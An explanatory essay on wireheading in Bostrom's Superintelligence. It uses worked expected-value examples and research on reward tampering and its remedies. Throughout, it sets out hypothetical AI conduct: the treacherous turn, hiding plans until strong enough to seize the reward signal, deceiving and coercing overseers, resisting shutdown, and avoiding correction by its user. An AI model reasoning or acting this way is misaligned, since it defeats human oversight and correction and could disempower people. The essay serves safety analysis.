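# Wireheading as a failure mode in Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

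## What does Bostrom mean by wireheading?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what could happen if people build machines far more intelligent than themselves. In chapter 8, he describes wireheading as one of several ways such a project might end in disaster. In his scenario, programmers give an AI the single aim of collecting as much reward as it can, and they plan to steer it by rewarding good behavior. This works while the AI is weak. Once nobody can stop it, the AI takes over the mechanism that issues the reward and holds the reward signal at its maximum.

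In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, a program acts, receives a numerical score as its reward, and changes so that whatever it did before a high score becomes more likely. The stream of scores is the reward signal. Programmers who train a system to play a video game this way have to specify only how to count points, not how to play.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it helps achieve a final goal. For example, someone who saves money to travel has an instrumental reason to save. Bostrom's example assumes an AI whose final goal is the reward signal itself. This assumption is stronger than it may look, because a system could learn from a score without the score becoming its final goal.

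The example also works only if the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power over all rivals, including humans, that no one can stop it. Bostrom argues earlier in the book that a modest lead could be enough to gain one. Suppose each project needs nine months to take its AI from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reaches the self-improvement stage.

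### Where the word comes from

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain worked as a reward. They put electrodes into the septal area and other regions and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever, which the rats did over and over. The Next Web's account (2021) describes a rat that seemed to want to do nothing else. Olds's later experiments showed how far rats would go to get more stimulation.

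The science-fiction writer Larry Niven turned this into a human addiction. A "wirehead" in his stories has an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre, and wireheads usually die because they stop looking after themselves. In a note, Bostrom tentatively credits Niven with the word and cites "The Defenseless Dead", a 1973 story. That date is probably four years late. Inventaire's catalogue entry *The Defenseless Dead* lists the story as the second about a detective named Gil Hamilton, and a wirehead's death is already central to the first, a novella later retitled "Death by Ecstasy". *Galaxy Science Fiction* published that novella in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", according to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025).

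Writers on AI had borrowed the term before Bostrom's book came out. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, starts from direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre and asks about the corresponding problem in machines. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* illustrates the idea with an imagined counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied it is. Something reaches in and turns the counter up, although the agent has achieved none of its goals. In Bostrom's example, however, a high counter is the AI's goal, so an AI that turns the counter up has succeeded by its own standard.

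### Malignant failure and perverse instantiation

Bostrom expects most failed attempts at superintelligence to be harmless, as when a project runs out of money or its AI never gets very clever. A "malignant" failure is one that involves an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom describes as a future mostly empty of whatever we have reason to value. It leaves no opportunity to try again, so at most one can ever happen. Only a project that got a great many things right could build a machine powerful enough to cause such a catastrophe.

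*Superintelligence 12* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, helps explain that last condition by comparing AI to satellite navigation. If you connect the wires inside the device wrongly, it will probably do nothing, but if you type in the wrong address, it will do a good job of taking you to the wrong place. Malignant failures are like typing in the wrong address, because the AI works but has the wrong goal.

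One malignant failure mode is perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligence satisfies its final goal as written but violates what its programmers intended. Bostrom starts with the goal "Make us smile". The AI paralyses human facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles, because this achieves the goal more fully than jokes would. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to make us happy, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Bostrom thinks it would be more efficient still to copy human minds into computers, record one minute of drugged ecstasy, and play it on a loop forever, provided that the copies still count as "us". Giving the AI a conscience does not help either, because an AI with the goal of avoiding pangs of guilt can remove whatever part of itself produces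 guilt.

The idea is much older than AI. *Superintelligence 12* mentions genies and King Midas. One participant in that discussion pointed out that a genie in a story twists the wish on purpose to teach somebody a lesson, whereas the AI just pursues its goal and harms whatever the goal left out. In a 2014 summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher attributes the programmers' mistake to innate and learned filters that keep strange solutions from occurring to people, and that the AI may not share.

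Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence may understand what its programmers meant. But its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what they meant, so knowing their intentions is useful to it only as a means to that goal. It could use that knowledge to pretend to care about their wishes until it was too strong for them to switch off or correct.

I find this reply convincing against the claim that understanding is enough.

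It does less to answer an objection from the reading group, where a participant argued that anyone who can specify "make ten paperclips" should also be able to specify "and otherwise let the world go on as usual". That objection depends largely on the two being equally hard to specify, but a count of paperclips is fairly easy to define, while "as usual" covers an enormous number of judgements about what matters. Danaher also mentions Richard Loosemore's criticism that the whole worry assumes one particular style of AI design.

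### The reward example, step by step

Bostrom's last example of perverse instantiation avoids the difficulty of putting human concepts into code, because reinforcement learning already supplies the goal: "Maximize the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal". An integral is a sum over continuous time, and "time-discounted" means that later reward counts for less. With time cut into steps, the AI maximizes

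V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1.

In a version of the example with invented figures, the highest possible reward per step is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A signal stuck at 1 forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the highest possible total. If the trainer controls the signal and gives an average reward of 0.6 per step for good work, that work is worth 60. As long as the AI cannot reach the reward mechanism, good work is its best option, and its behaviour looks just as the programmers hoped.

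Suppose the AI now sees a way to take over the mechanism. If it succeeds, it gets 100. If it fails, the trainers shut it down and it gets nothing more. An attempt with probability q of success is worth 100q, which exceeds the 60 it expects from continuing to work only when q is above 0.6. A weak AI with poor odds therefore keeps working. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage has a q close to 1, and its best action becomes, in Bostrom's words, "seizing control of the reward mechanism", even though its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom calls this pattern the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes when it is strong, so the programmers can infer little about its future behavior from its good record.

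By the same arithmetic, an AI might interfere with its reward well before it could dominate the world, if the mechanism were poorly guarded or the penalty for getting caught were small. But the programmers could notice, switch it off and try again, so the failure would not be malignant in Bostrom's sense.

Bostrom adds a general reason to expect the shortcut. An animal or a human usually has to do something in the world to reach a pleasant inner state, such as finding food. A digital mind with full control of its internal state can set that state directly, which makes the outward actions unnecessary. This argument depends heavily on "full control". A program does not automatically have access to the memory that holds its reward, and the reward may come from another computer or from a person at a keyboard. In that case the AI has to act on the outside world, by breaking into the computer or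 coercing the person. Bostrom's phrase about seizing the mechanism covers these routes, but his contrast with animals fits them less well.

This example is easy to confuse with the one about electrodes, because "wireheading" originally referred to electrodes in the brain. An AI that stimulates people's pleasure centres with electrodes has a final goal about people. In the reward example, the AI raises its own reward signal. It doesn't need to make any human feel anything, and humans matter to it only so far as they can help or hinder it in getting reward.

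### Where wireheading shades into other failures

Bostrom gives no test for distinguishing wireheading from other perverse instantiations. Stuart Armstrong proposed one in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), using the example of an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure.

| What the AI does | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | Wireheading |
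| Alters the input wire to the counter | Wireheading |
| Threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire | Wireheading |
| Takes over the world's barometers and sets them to read high | Wireheading |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Wireheading |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | A failure of alignment, but not clearly wireheading |
| Builds one dome around the planet and pumps in air | Not wireheading |

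Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating what he calls a narrow measurement channel, so that it no longer measures the intended goal, instead of moving towards that goal. A barometer is a narrow channel because it is tiny compared with the atmosphere. Armstrong treats the carbon dioxide case differently because carbon dioxide changes the atmosphere itself, on the same scale as the goal.

Small domes could grow and merge until they became one big dome, so Armstrong concludes that some cases must be ambiguous. A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. The commenter may be right about which AIs we should expect, but that does not make the definition of wireheading precise.

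Armstrong's definition also depends on what people wanted. If they care only about the score, an AI that seizes the score has done what they wanted. Bostrom's reward example fits the definition easily because the programmers wanted good behaviour and used reward to track it, and the AI seized the reward. The smiling example arguably fits too, if the programmers chose smiles as a sign of happiness and the AI took control of that sign. Armstrong's category is therefore probably wider than Bostrom's, since Bostrom uses "wireheading" only for cases involving the AI's own reward.

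Other writers use the term more broadly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI found that it could score by circling forever and hitting the same targets, without finishing the course. The Next Web presents this as wireheading. Armstrong thinks it probably isn't, because hitting targets is part of what players are meant to do and the AI never took over a measuring device. He would be more willing to use the word if the same circling earned a high score in a much richer game such as SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect building a whole city.

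CoastRunners is a clear case of reward hacking, the broader class of ways to score highly without doing the intended task. Another commenter on Armstrong's post divided reward hacking into exploiting a flaw in the scoring process, as the boat did, and modifying the process, as Bostrom's AI does. The second kind is called reward tampering, and the agent might do it by interfering with the reward function, its own observations, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback.

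A third commenter doubted that the distinction was worth drawing, arguing that the remedy in every case is a reward that matches the real goal. That would work for the boat, whose designers could have rewarded finishing the race, but not for Bostrom's AI. Even if the trainer rewarded exactly the right behaviour every time, an AI able to overwrite the signal would still get more reward by overwriting it.

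## Why would an AI with maximum reward go on acquiring resources?

Bostrom rejects the view that an AI would become passive once it had fixed its reward signal at the maximum. On that view, the AI would have nothing left to do, so it would "turn on, tune in, drop out" like a heroin addict and lose interest in the outside world. Larry Niven's wireheads are passive in this way, and they usually die because they stop looking after themselves. If a wireheaded AI behaved like them, the failure would be benign, because the programmers would have a useless machine and could try again.

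Bostrom replies that even an addict acts to secure the next dose. Tyler makes the same point in *The Wirehead Problem*, noting that heroin addicts need cash and that some turn to crime and violence to get it. A wirehead can be dangerous because it may have to work to maintain its pleasant state.

Addiction is weak evidence either way, though. Tyler also describes a rat that lost interest in food, water and sex when it could stimulate itself, which fits the passive picture rather well. But a rat has to spend its time pressing the lever, whereas an AI might only have to hold a number in memory, leaving nearly all its computing power free. Ring and Orseau draw this contrast in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* for a theoretical agent that can overwrite its own inputs. Their reinforcement learning agent sets its reward to the maximum but, unlike a human drug user, can still reason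 and receive information from the world.

### The argument for unlimited expansion

Bostrom's reply is short, and it combines several premises:

1. The AI's goal covers future reward as well as present reward.
2. There is always some chance that something will disrupt the signal.
3. More resources can always lower that chance a little.
4. Keeping the signal at its maximum takes up little of the AI's capacity.
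5. The AI wants nothing except reward, so no other goal competes for the remaining capacity.
6. The AI has a decisive strategic advantage, so no one can stop it.

If all of these hold, the AI keeps acquiring resources as long as it can find a use for them. It could build one more backup system, for example. If it runs out of ideas for defences, it could build more computers to search for dangers it has overlooked. If its reward signal has no upper limit, it could also use more memory to store a larger number.

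In chapter 7, Bostrom makes a more general version of this argument. A superintelligence that cared only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet, would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could use the material to fortify that region and to build computers that work out how to use the region better. Expansion would take little effort, because one successful launch of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, could start the colonization of much of the observable universe. The AI might therefore keep expanding indefinitely, even if each addition helped much less than the one before. The same reasoning applies to a wireheaded AI, because the hardware that holds its reward signal is a very small region.

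Bostrom's AI expands only because expansion protects its reward, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI enjoying power. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That may be a fair criticism of some stories, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument.

The argument depends on expansion having almost no downside for the AI. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states this condition for an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the AI could keep testing them, and acquire resources for more tests, if doing so had "no relevant cost" and no other action had a higher expected value.

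### What extra protection is worth

The invented example from the previous section shows how much depends on cost. The AI gets a reward of 1 per step, and its discount factor γ is 0.99. Let h be the chance, at each step, that something cuts off the signal for good. The AI receives the reward k steps from now only if the signal survives that long, which has probability (1 − h)ᵏ. The expected value is therefore

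V = 1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

| Risk of disruption per step (h) | Expected value (V) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3 | |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 40.7 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.00001 | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 |

The gains from reducing risk shrink quickly, but they stay above zero as long as any risk remains. An AI that can reduce the risk without giving anything up will therefore always do so.

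Now suppose the AI can cut the risk tenfold only by giving up a fixed share of its reward at every step. At h = 0.0001, this is worthwhile only if the share is below about 0.9%. Likewise, if the construction project has more than about a 0.9% chance of destroying the signal at the outset, the AI does better to leave things as they are. Once h has fallen to one in a billion, even removing the risk entirely would not justify a project with more than about a one in ten million chance of destroying the signal.

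Large projects can backfire. A distant copy of the AI might malfunction and become a rival, or the probes might provoke another civilization. Bostrom acknowledges that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to expand using few resources or that face competitors of similar power. He adds that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands.

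In chapter 9, Bostrom also describes a more exotic reason an AI might not take over. It might suspect that it is in a computer simulation whose makers reward cooperation and punish rebellion. If its goal takes few resources to satisfy, the prospect of that reward could outweigh the gains from taking over, even if the AI really had a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's examples include an AI that wants 45 virtual paperclips. A wireheaded AI with a capped reward seems fairly similar, since it can get 99% of the possible value with modest protection.

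For these reasons, unlimited expansion is the weakest part of Bostrom's conclusion. The danger to people is harder to dismiss, because it arises much earlier. When the AI first took control, people would probably be among the largest risks to it, because they might switch it off or build a rival. Removing that risk belongs near the top of the table, where the gains are large. An AI that stopped expanding at h = 0.0001 could already have disempowered humanity.

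Competition for resources could harm people too. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may have an incentive to take control of its own reward. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, if the paper's assumptions hold, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

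### How far ahead the AI looks

An AI with γ = 0 counts only the present reward. Its V is 1 whatever the value of h, so it has no reason to protect the signal beyond the current step. A small positive γ gives it only a weak reason. At γ = 0.5, cutting the risk h from 0.001 to zero raises V only from 1.998 to 2.

Even an AI with γ = 0.99 may be less patient than it seems. Its effective horizon is about 100 steps, or under two minutes if each step lasts a second. If a project takes 1,000 steps to reduce the risk, discounting multiplies its benefit by about 0.00004. Sending probes to another galaxy would be worth almost nothing to such an AI, so even a tiny immediate loss of reward would rule it out.

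In a note to chapter 7, Bostrom argues that discounting sets no date at which expansion must end. Resources acquired in the distant future have little value today, but the resources spent on a probe launched in the distant future also count for little today. This argument works well when the benefit of each step comes soon after the spending, but it is weaker for a project that uses resources now and brings its benefit in a thousand years. In the preceding note, Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage investment in technology.

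*Superintelligence 12* likewise suggests making long-term infrastructure less attractive to an AI by giving it short time horizons and goals that take few resources to satisfy. One participant doubted that an endlessly optimizing AI could get started, because nobody would pay its electricity bill. That may well be true of an AI that depends on customers, but an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could take the electricity.

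### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom calls this kind of outcome infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and, as a side effect, prevents humanity from realizing its potential for a valuable future. Like perverse instantiation, it is a malignant failure mode.

In the reward example, seizing the signal is the perverse instantiation, and building backups, defences and computers to secure it is the infrastructure profusion. The seizure alone might do little harm. Most of the destruction comes from the AI's effort to keep control of the signal.

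Bostrom's other examples separate the two failures more clearly. In one, an AI has the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproven when Bostrom wrote. The AI converts the Solar System, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. The answer is what they asked for, so all the harm comes from the infrastructure. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible could fail both ways, by building too many factories and by making far more paperclips than anyone wanted.

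Limiting the number of paperclips may not help. An AI that wants at least a million will keep making more in case it has miscounted. An AI that wants exactly a million will stop there but keep counting and inspecting them, and may build vast computers to check for mistakes it has overlooked. Bostrom's reason is that a sensible agent is never completely certain of an empirical fact, so it can always become a little more confident.

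The argument for infrastructure profusion is stronger for a wireheaded AI than for one that makes paperclips. Once a paperclip AI has finished its work, its reasons to continue depend on far-fetched possibilities, such as having hallucinated the paperclips. A wireheaded AI can be quite sure that its reward is at the maximum and still have reason to acquire resources, because hardware failure, asteroids or people who might switch it off could end that reward later.

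Bostrom also considers an AI that accepts any plan it judges good enough. In the reward example, it might stop searching once it found a plan with an expected value of at least 99. Making a few backups might meet that standard, but so might converting the galaxy into defences, and the AI might think of the second plan first.

### Could a wireheaded AI disable itself?

Bostrom concedes in note 7 to chapter 8 that some reinforcement learning systems might respond to discovering wireheading with "safe incapacitation" instead of infrastructure profusion. He gives no examples and warns only that relying on this outcome could easily go wrong.

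The AI might damage its own ability to plan. A simple system may learn only by comparing the scores that follow different actions. If it fixes the score at the maximum, every action appears equally good, and it may gradually lose any reason to prefer one over another. It could also overwrite memory that its planner needs. An AI that can predict the consequences of its actions would have good reason to avoid both outcomes, because it needs to plan to protect its future reward. Safe incapacitation of this kind would therefore probably have to happen by accident.

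Tomasik (2014) expects simple learners to fail in roughly this harmless way. A robot that seeks light might press itself against a bulb forever and do nothing else important. More sophisticated AIs with goals about the outside world would generally refuse to wirehead, because they would foresee that fake rewards would stop them from achieving those goals. They would still probably expand into space to gain computing power and protect themselves. Tomasik calls the argument speculative.

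On this account, most AIs that wirehead do not expand. Bostrom's example does both, because it understands the world well but has the reward signal itself as its final goal. Tomasik briefly describes such an agent, which rewrites its code to report the maximum reward, but does not discuss it further. His reasons for expansion seem to apply to it too, since computing power and protection would help it keep its reward.

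Alternatively, the AI might falsify its beliefs. If it could make itself believe that h was zero, it would see no need for defences. Whether it would want to do this depends on how it evaluates the change. Tomasik distinguishes agents that judge an action by the standards they hold before taking it from agents that judge it by the standards they will hold afterwards. An AI that cares about the reward it will actually receive, and judges the change beforehand, would see that the false belief would leave the reward signal unprotected, whereas an AI that cares only about its own later estimate of future reward might deceive itself.

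An AI that ends up passively deceiving itself might still take precautions first, some of them violent. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that has to replace its view of the world with false observations to achieve its goal. If something in the world could destroy the agent, they think it might first look for a safe state, for example by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

Their result for the reinforcement learning agent is closer to Bostrom's conclusion. They study a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with a simpleton that always sets its observations to zero. The original program can give itself a reward of 1 at every step while it keeps running, so the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

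Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this result depends on death being worse than continued reward. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and related agents. In their model, death has the same value as receiving zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can therefore reverse its behaviour.

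For a wireheaded AI on the lower scale, the maximum reward is 0, which is also the value of death, so it would have no reason to prefer maximum reward forever over being destroyed. It would still have reason to resist anyone who tried to restore the ordinary negative rewards. Martin and colleagues suggest that a preference for death might serve as a safeguard against runaway self-improvement, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

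They also find that the longer AIXI survives, the lower it estimates its risk of death, because it can never observe its own death. This estimate tends towards zero even if the true risk does not. An AI like this might lose interest in further defences. But it can also go on believing that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. If it had always guarded its reward, it might remain convinced that stopping would be fatal.

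Some experimental evidence shows agents settling for less reward than they could get. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports tests on two tasks in which small agents could relieve an artificial need themselves instead of solving the task. The total reward from relief was provably capped, and solving the task was the best strategy at every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks, agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, relieved the need and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for relieving the need brought them back to the task.

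These agents look more like Bostrom's addict than his expanding superintelligence. They show that a trained system may settle for easy reward even when a better strategy exists, and that a small penalty can change its behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that plans far ahead, because an agent whose episode is about to end has no future reward to protect.

### Reasons to prepare before taking control

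In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the prospect of seizing its reward could affect an AI's behaviour long before it does so. They compare the AI to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish for doing tricks. Once the cub becomes a grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and has no reason to do the tricks. Similarly, an AI could overwrite the computer memory that stores its reward, giving itself the maximum at every step even when it could not do what people asked.

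But if people noticed, they could shut it down. The AI would therefore do better to hide its intentions and gain power until it had a workable plan for taking control, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Afterwards it would need electricity and replacement parts for as long as it wanted reward, so it might take control of much of the economy. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the mere possibility of future reward tampering would give the AI strong reasons for self-preservation and deception now.

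Those reasons are stronger the more patient the AI is. In the earlier example, honest work is worth 60 and permanent control of the signal is worth 100. Suppose the AI is certain it can take control safely after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, that prospect adds about 14.6 to the value of continuing to work, so the AI has a substantial reason to keep its plans secret. If it has to wait 1,000 steps, the prospect adds less than 0.002. Deception would then be a mistake if it carried even a 0.01% risk of immediate shutdown.

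A more patient AI, with γ = 0.9999, would reach a different answer. Honest work is worth 6,000 to it, and the same wait of 1,000 steps still leaves an expected gain of about 3,600. It could accept a considerable risk of discovery to preserve its chance of taking control.

An AI has a reason to preserve itself even if it never tampers with its reward, because it loses all future reward if people switch it off. Bengio and colleagues expect almost any goal to give a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power. An AI that plans to tamper later has a further reason to hide what it intends to do with that power, and to make sure that people cannot take back the reward mechanism.

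## Which designs have a reason to seize their reward, and which do not?

The AIs discussed so far have their own reward signal as their final goal. Designers could instead try to build an AI that values the state of the world the signal was meant to measure. Suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If its final goal is to receive a 1, rewiring the sensor to read 1 is as good as winning, and more reliable. A program whose final goal is to win gains nothing by rewiring the sensor, because that doesn't change the position on the board.

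*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses this example and compares it to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. An agent would enter the machine if it valued its reward signal, but not if it valued the state of the world.

### Reward tokens

Bostrom relies on this distinction in chapter 9, where he discusses controlling an AI by giving it an incentive to cooperate. He imagines an AI whose final goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button. The button can be made of Play-Doh and do nothing. The AI will cooperate as long as it believes cooperation makes a press less likely. It gains nothing by deceiving itself, because its goal is about the button, not its own beliefs.

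A refinement, which Bostrom credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, replaces the button with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that the programmers generate before they build the AI. The AI's final goal is to receive these tokens. The programmers hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and keep the rest where they can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. The AI could rewire itself to believe that it had received a token, but this would not achieve its goal of actually receiving one.

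In Bostrom's version, the first token gives the AI 99% of its maximum utility, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Later tokens are worth very little, which discourages long-term plots. He concludes that the AI will always cooperate if it believes it has at least a 2% chance of losing the next token by defecting and less than a 1% chance of losing it by cooperating.

Cooperation has the higher expected utility if losing the next token means losing all the later ones too. If the total remaining utility is 1, cooperation gives the AI a better than 99% chance of a token worth 0.99. That makes cooperation worth more than 0.9801 from the next token alone, and about 0.99 with later tokens included. Defection has at most a 98% chance of success and could bring at most 1, so it is worth no more than 0.98.

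The margin is about one percentage point, and it depends on the AI trusting people. Bostrom points out that the operators might change their minds, demand more, fail to notice that the AI has done its part, or become incapacitated. If the AI put those risks at 5% and its risk of failing to steal the tokens at 3%, it would do better to steal them. The AI might also work out the numbers from traces in somebody's brain or in the device that generated them. The scheme also requires people to be able to tell whether the AI's work is in their interest.

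The tokens therefore remove the AI's reason to deceive itself but leave it a reason to steal tokens. Valuing something in the world protects against wireheading only in the narrow sense of faking a signal, because an AI that can take the valued thing by force may still have a reason to do so.

Bostrom returns to wireheading in chapter 12, which is about how to give an AI good values. A reinforcement learner may gradually build an evaluation function, such as an estimate of how promising each backgammon position is. He argues that the learner is then learning which situations lead to reward, while its final goal is still reward. He therefore considers wireheading likely once the learner's model of the world is good enough for it to discover the option. In a note, he limits this claim to methods that produce an agent whose final goal is reward, and adds that most methods in use do this. The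 next section examines whether they do.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied agents that can falsify their observations with a hypothetical device called a delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a rule for changing whatever the environment sends back. It can choose a rule that puts the maximum reward in every observation.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarizes their argument with two inequalities. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be its average reward from ordinary behaviour, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), because the agent gets r if the box exists and cannot get more than 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore certainly use the box when

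P > rP + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and for r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that already earns a high reward therefore needs a higher P before it should use the box, but exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary. The threshold favours ordinary behaviour, since it assumes a perfect reward whenever the box does not exist. If ordinary behaviour brings 0.5 in either case, the agent should use the box once P exceeds 0.5. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

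Agents that receive no reward can also have this problem. Ring and Orseau considered a goal-seeking agent, which succeeds when its observations match a goal, and a prediction-seeking agent, which succeeds when it correctly predicts its next observation. Both use the delusion box. The goal-seeking agent uses it to see its goal achieved at once, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use the box, because it prefers histories that it considered improbable and would find little surprising in observations it had programmed itself.

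So replacing reward with a goal does not prevent wireheading if the goal is about what the agent observes.

### Goals about a model of the world

In Hibbard's remedy, the agent first infers a model of the world from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He wants them to be happy, and he judges from his model of the house that they are resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs would change what he sees but not that judgement, because he would know it was a film.

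If z is a possible history of hidden states in the model, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z)

where the sum runs over every z. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if a diamond is safe and 0 if it is not, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is safe. Its utility is 0.7. It could use a delusion box to show itself a safe diamond, but it would remember turning on the box, so the picture would be no evidence about the diamond. The estimate would stay at 0.7, and the agent would lose the ability to notice a thief.

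Hibbard's method works only if the designers can connect the utility function to a model the agent has not learned yet. He proposes giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which it matches to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method cannot work in a completely unknown environment. Hibbard supports it with two simple examples, not a general proof.

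A wrong match seems more dangerous than no match. If the specification of a happy person also fitted a mannequin with a painted smile, an agent with an accurate model of the world could still fill it with mannequins. That would be perverse instantiation without self-deception. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies to a related worry that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a good answer when the model is wrong, but it doesn't help when only the specification is wrong.

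Bostrom discusses a similar approach, in which the utility function depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The function could penalize histories that show signs of self-deception. He thinks this approach avoids wireheading in principle, but that the function would be forbiddingly difficult to write.

### Learning the goal from reward

A value learner is an attempt to combine the benefits of a utility function, which is hard to write down, with those of rewards, which are easy to give. Its fixed goal is to do whatever is valuable according to some source, and it uses evidence to find out what that is. Bostrom compares the source to a letter in a sealed envelope. The goal must refer to the letter as it was at a particular time, because otherwise the AI could replace it with one describing something easier to do.

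Everitt and Hutter apply this idea to reward by designing an agent that treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. This alone does not remove the incentive to wirehead, because an agent that believes whatever the reward indicates can rewire its sensor to read 1 and conclude that it has reached a state of utility 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained agent of this type values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

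One proposed solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts the reward the agent will observe in a given state, and C gives the reward the state ought to produce, according to the agent's current beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every state that might result.

Suppose the chess program has no idea which positions are wins, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. C gives each reward a probability of 1/3. If the program rewires its sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability close to 1. Because B and C disagree, the program may not rewire the sensor. The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden ways of tampering with it. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the agent chooses actions for their effects on the world, as judged by its current beliefs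 about utility, and has no incentive to falsify the reward. It can still learn from rewards it did not arrange.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it needs several assumptions:

- B and C agree whenever nothing has interfered with the sensor.
- At least one permitted action exists.
- The observed reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts it.

The first is the hardest to satisfy, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to achieve it robustly. The third excludes accidents, hackers and trainers who make mistakes.

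Some tampering also passes the test. If the chess program replaced its sensor with a device that showed −1, 0 or 1 at random, B would give each a probability of 1/3, just as C does. The program would have no incentive to do this for reward, but the rule would still allow it as a side effect of another action, and the program would then learn nonsense from the random numbers.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

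*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a score, or it can feed that program false information, as the delusion box does.

To protect the reward function, they develop an idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent predicts how much reward it will receive, including reward from any future version of the function. The alternative is to score every predicted future with the function the agent has now. At time k, the agent's objective changes from

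Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θ is the reward function in force at the time its subscript shows. Rewriting tomorrow's function no longer raises today's estimate. It is much like putting a date on Bostrom's letter.

They illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Stepping on a second square flips the value of rocks between −1 and +1, and stepping on a third does the same for diamonds.

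| Agent | What the best version of it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the two squares, and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores later changes to it | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

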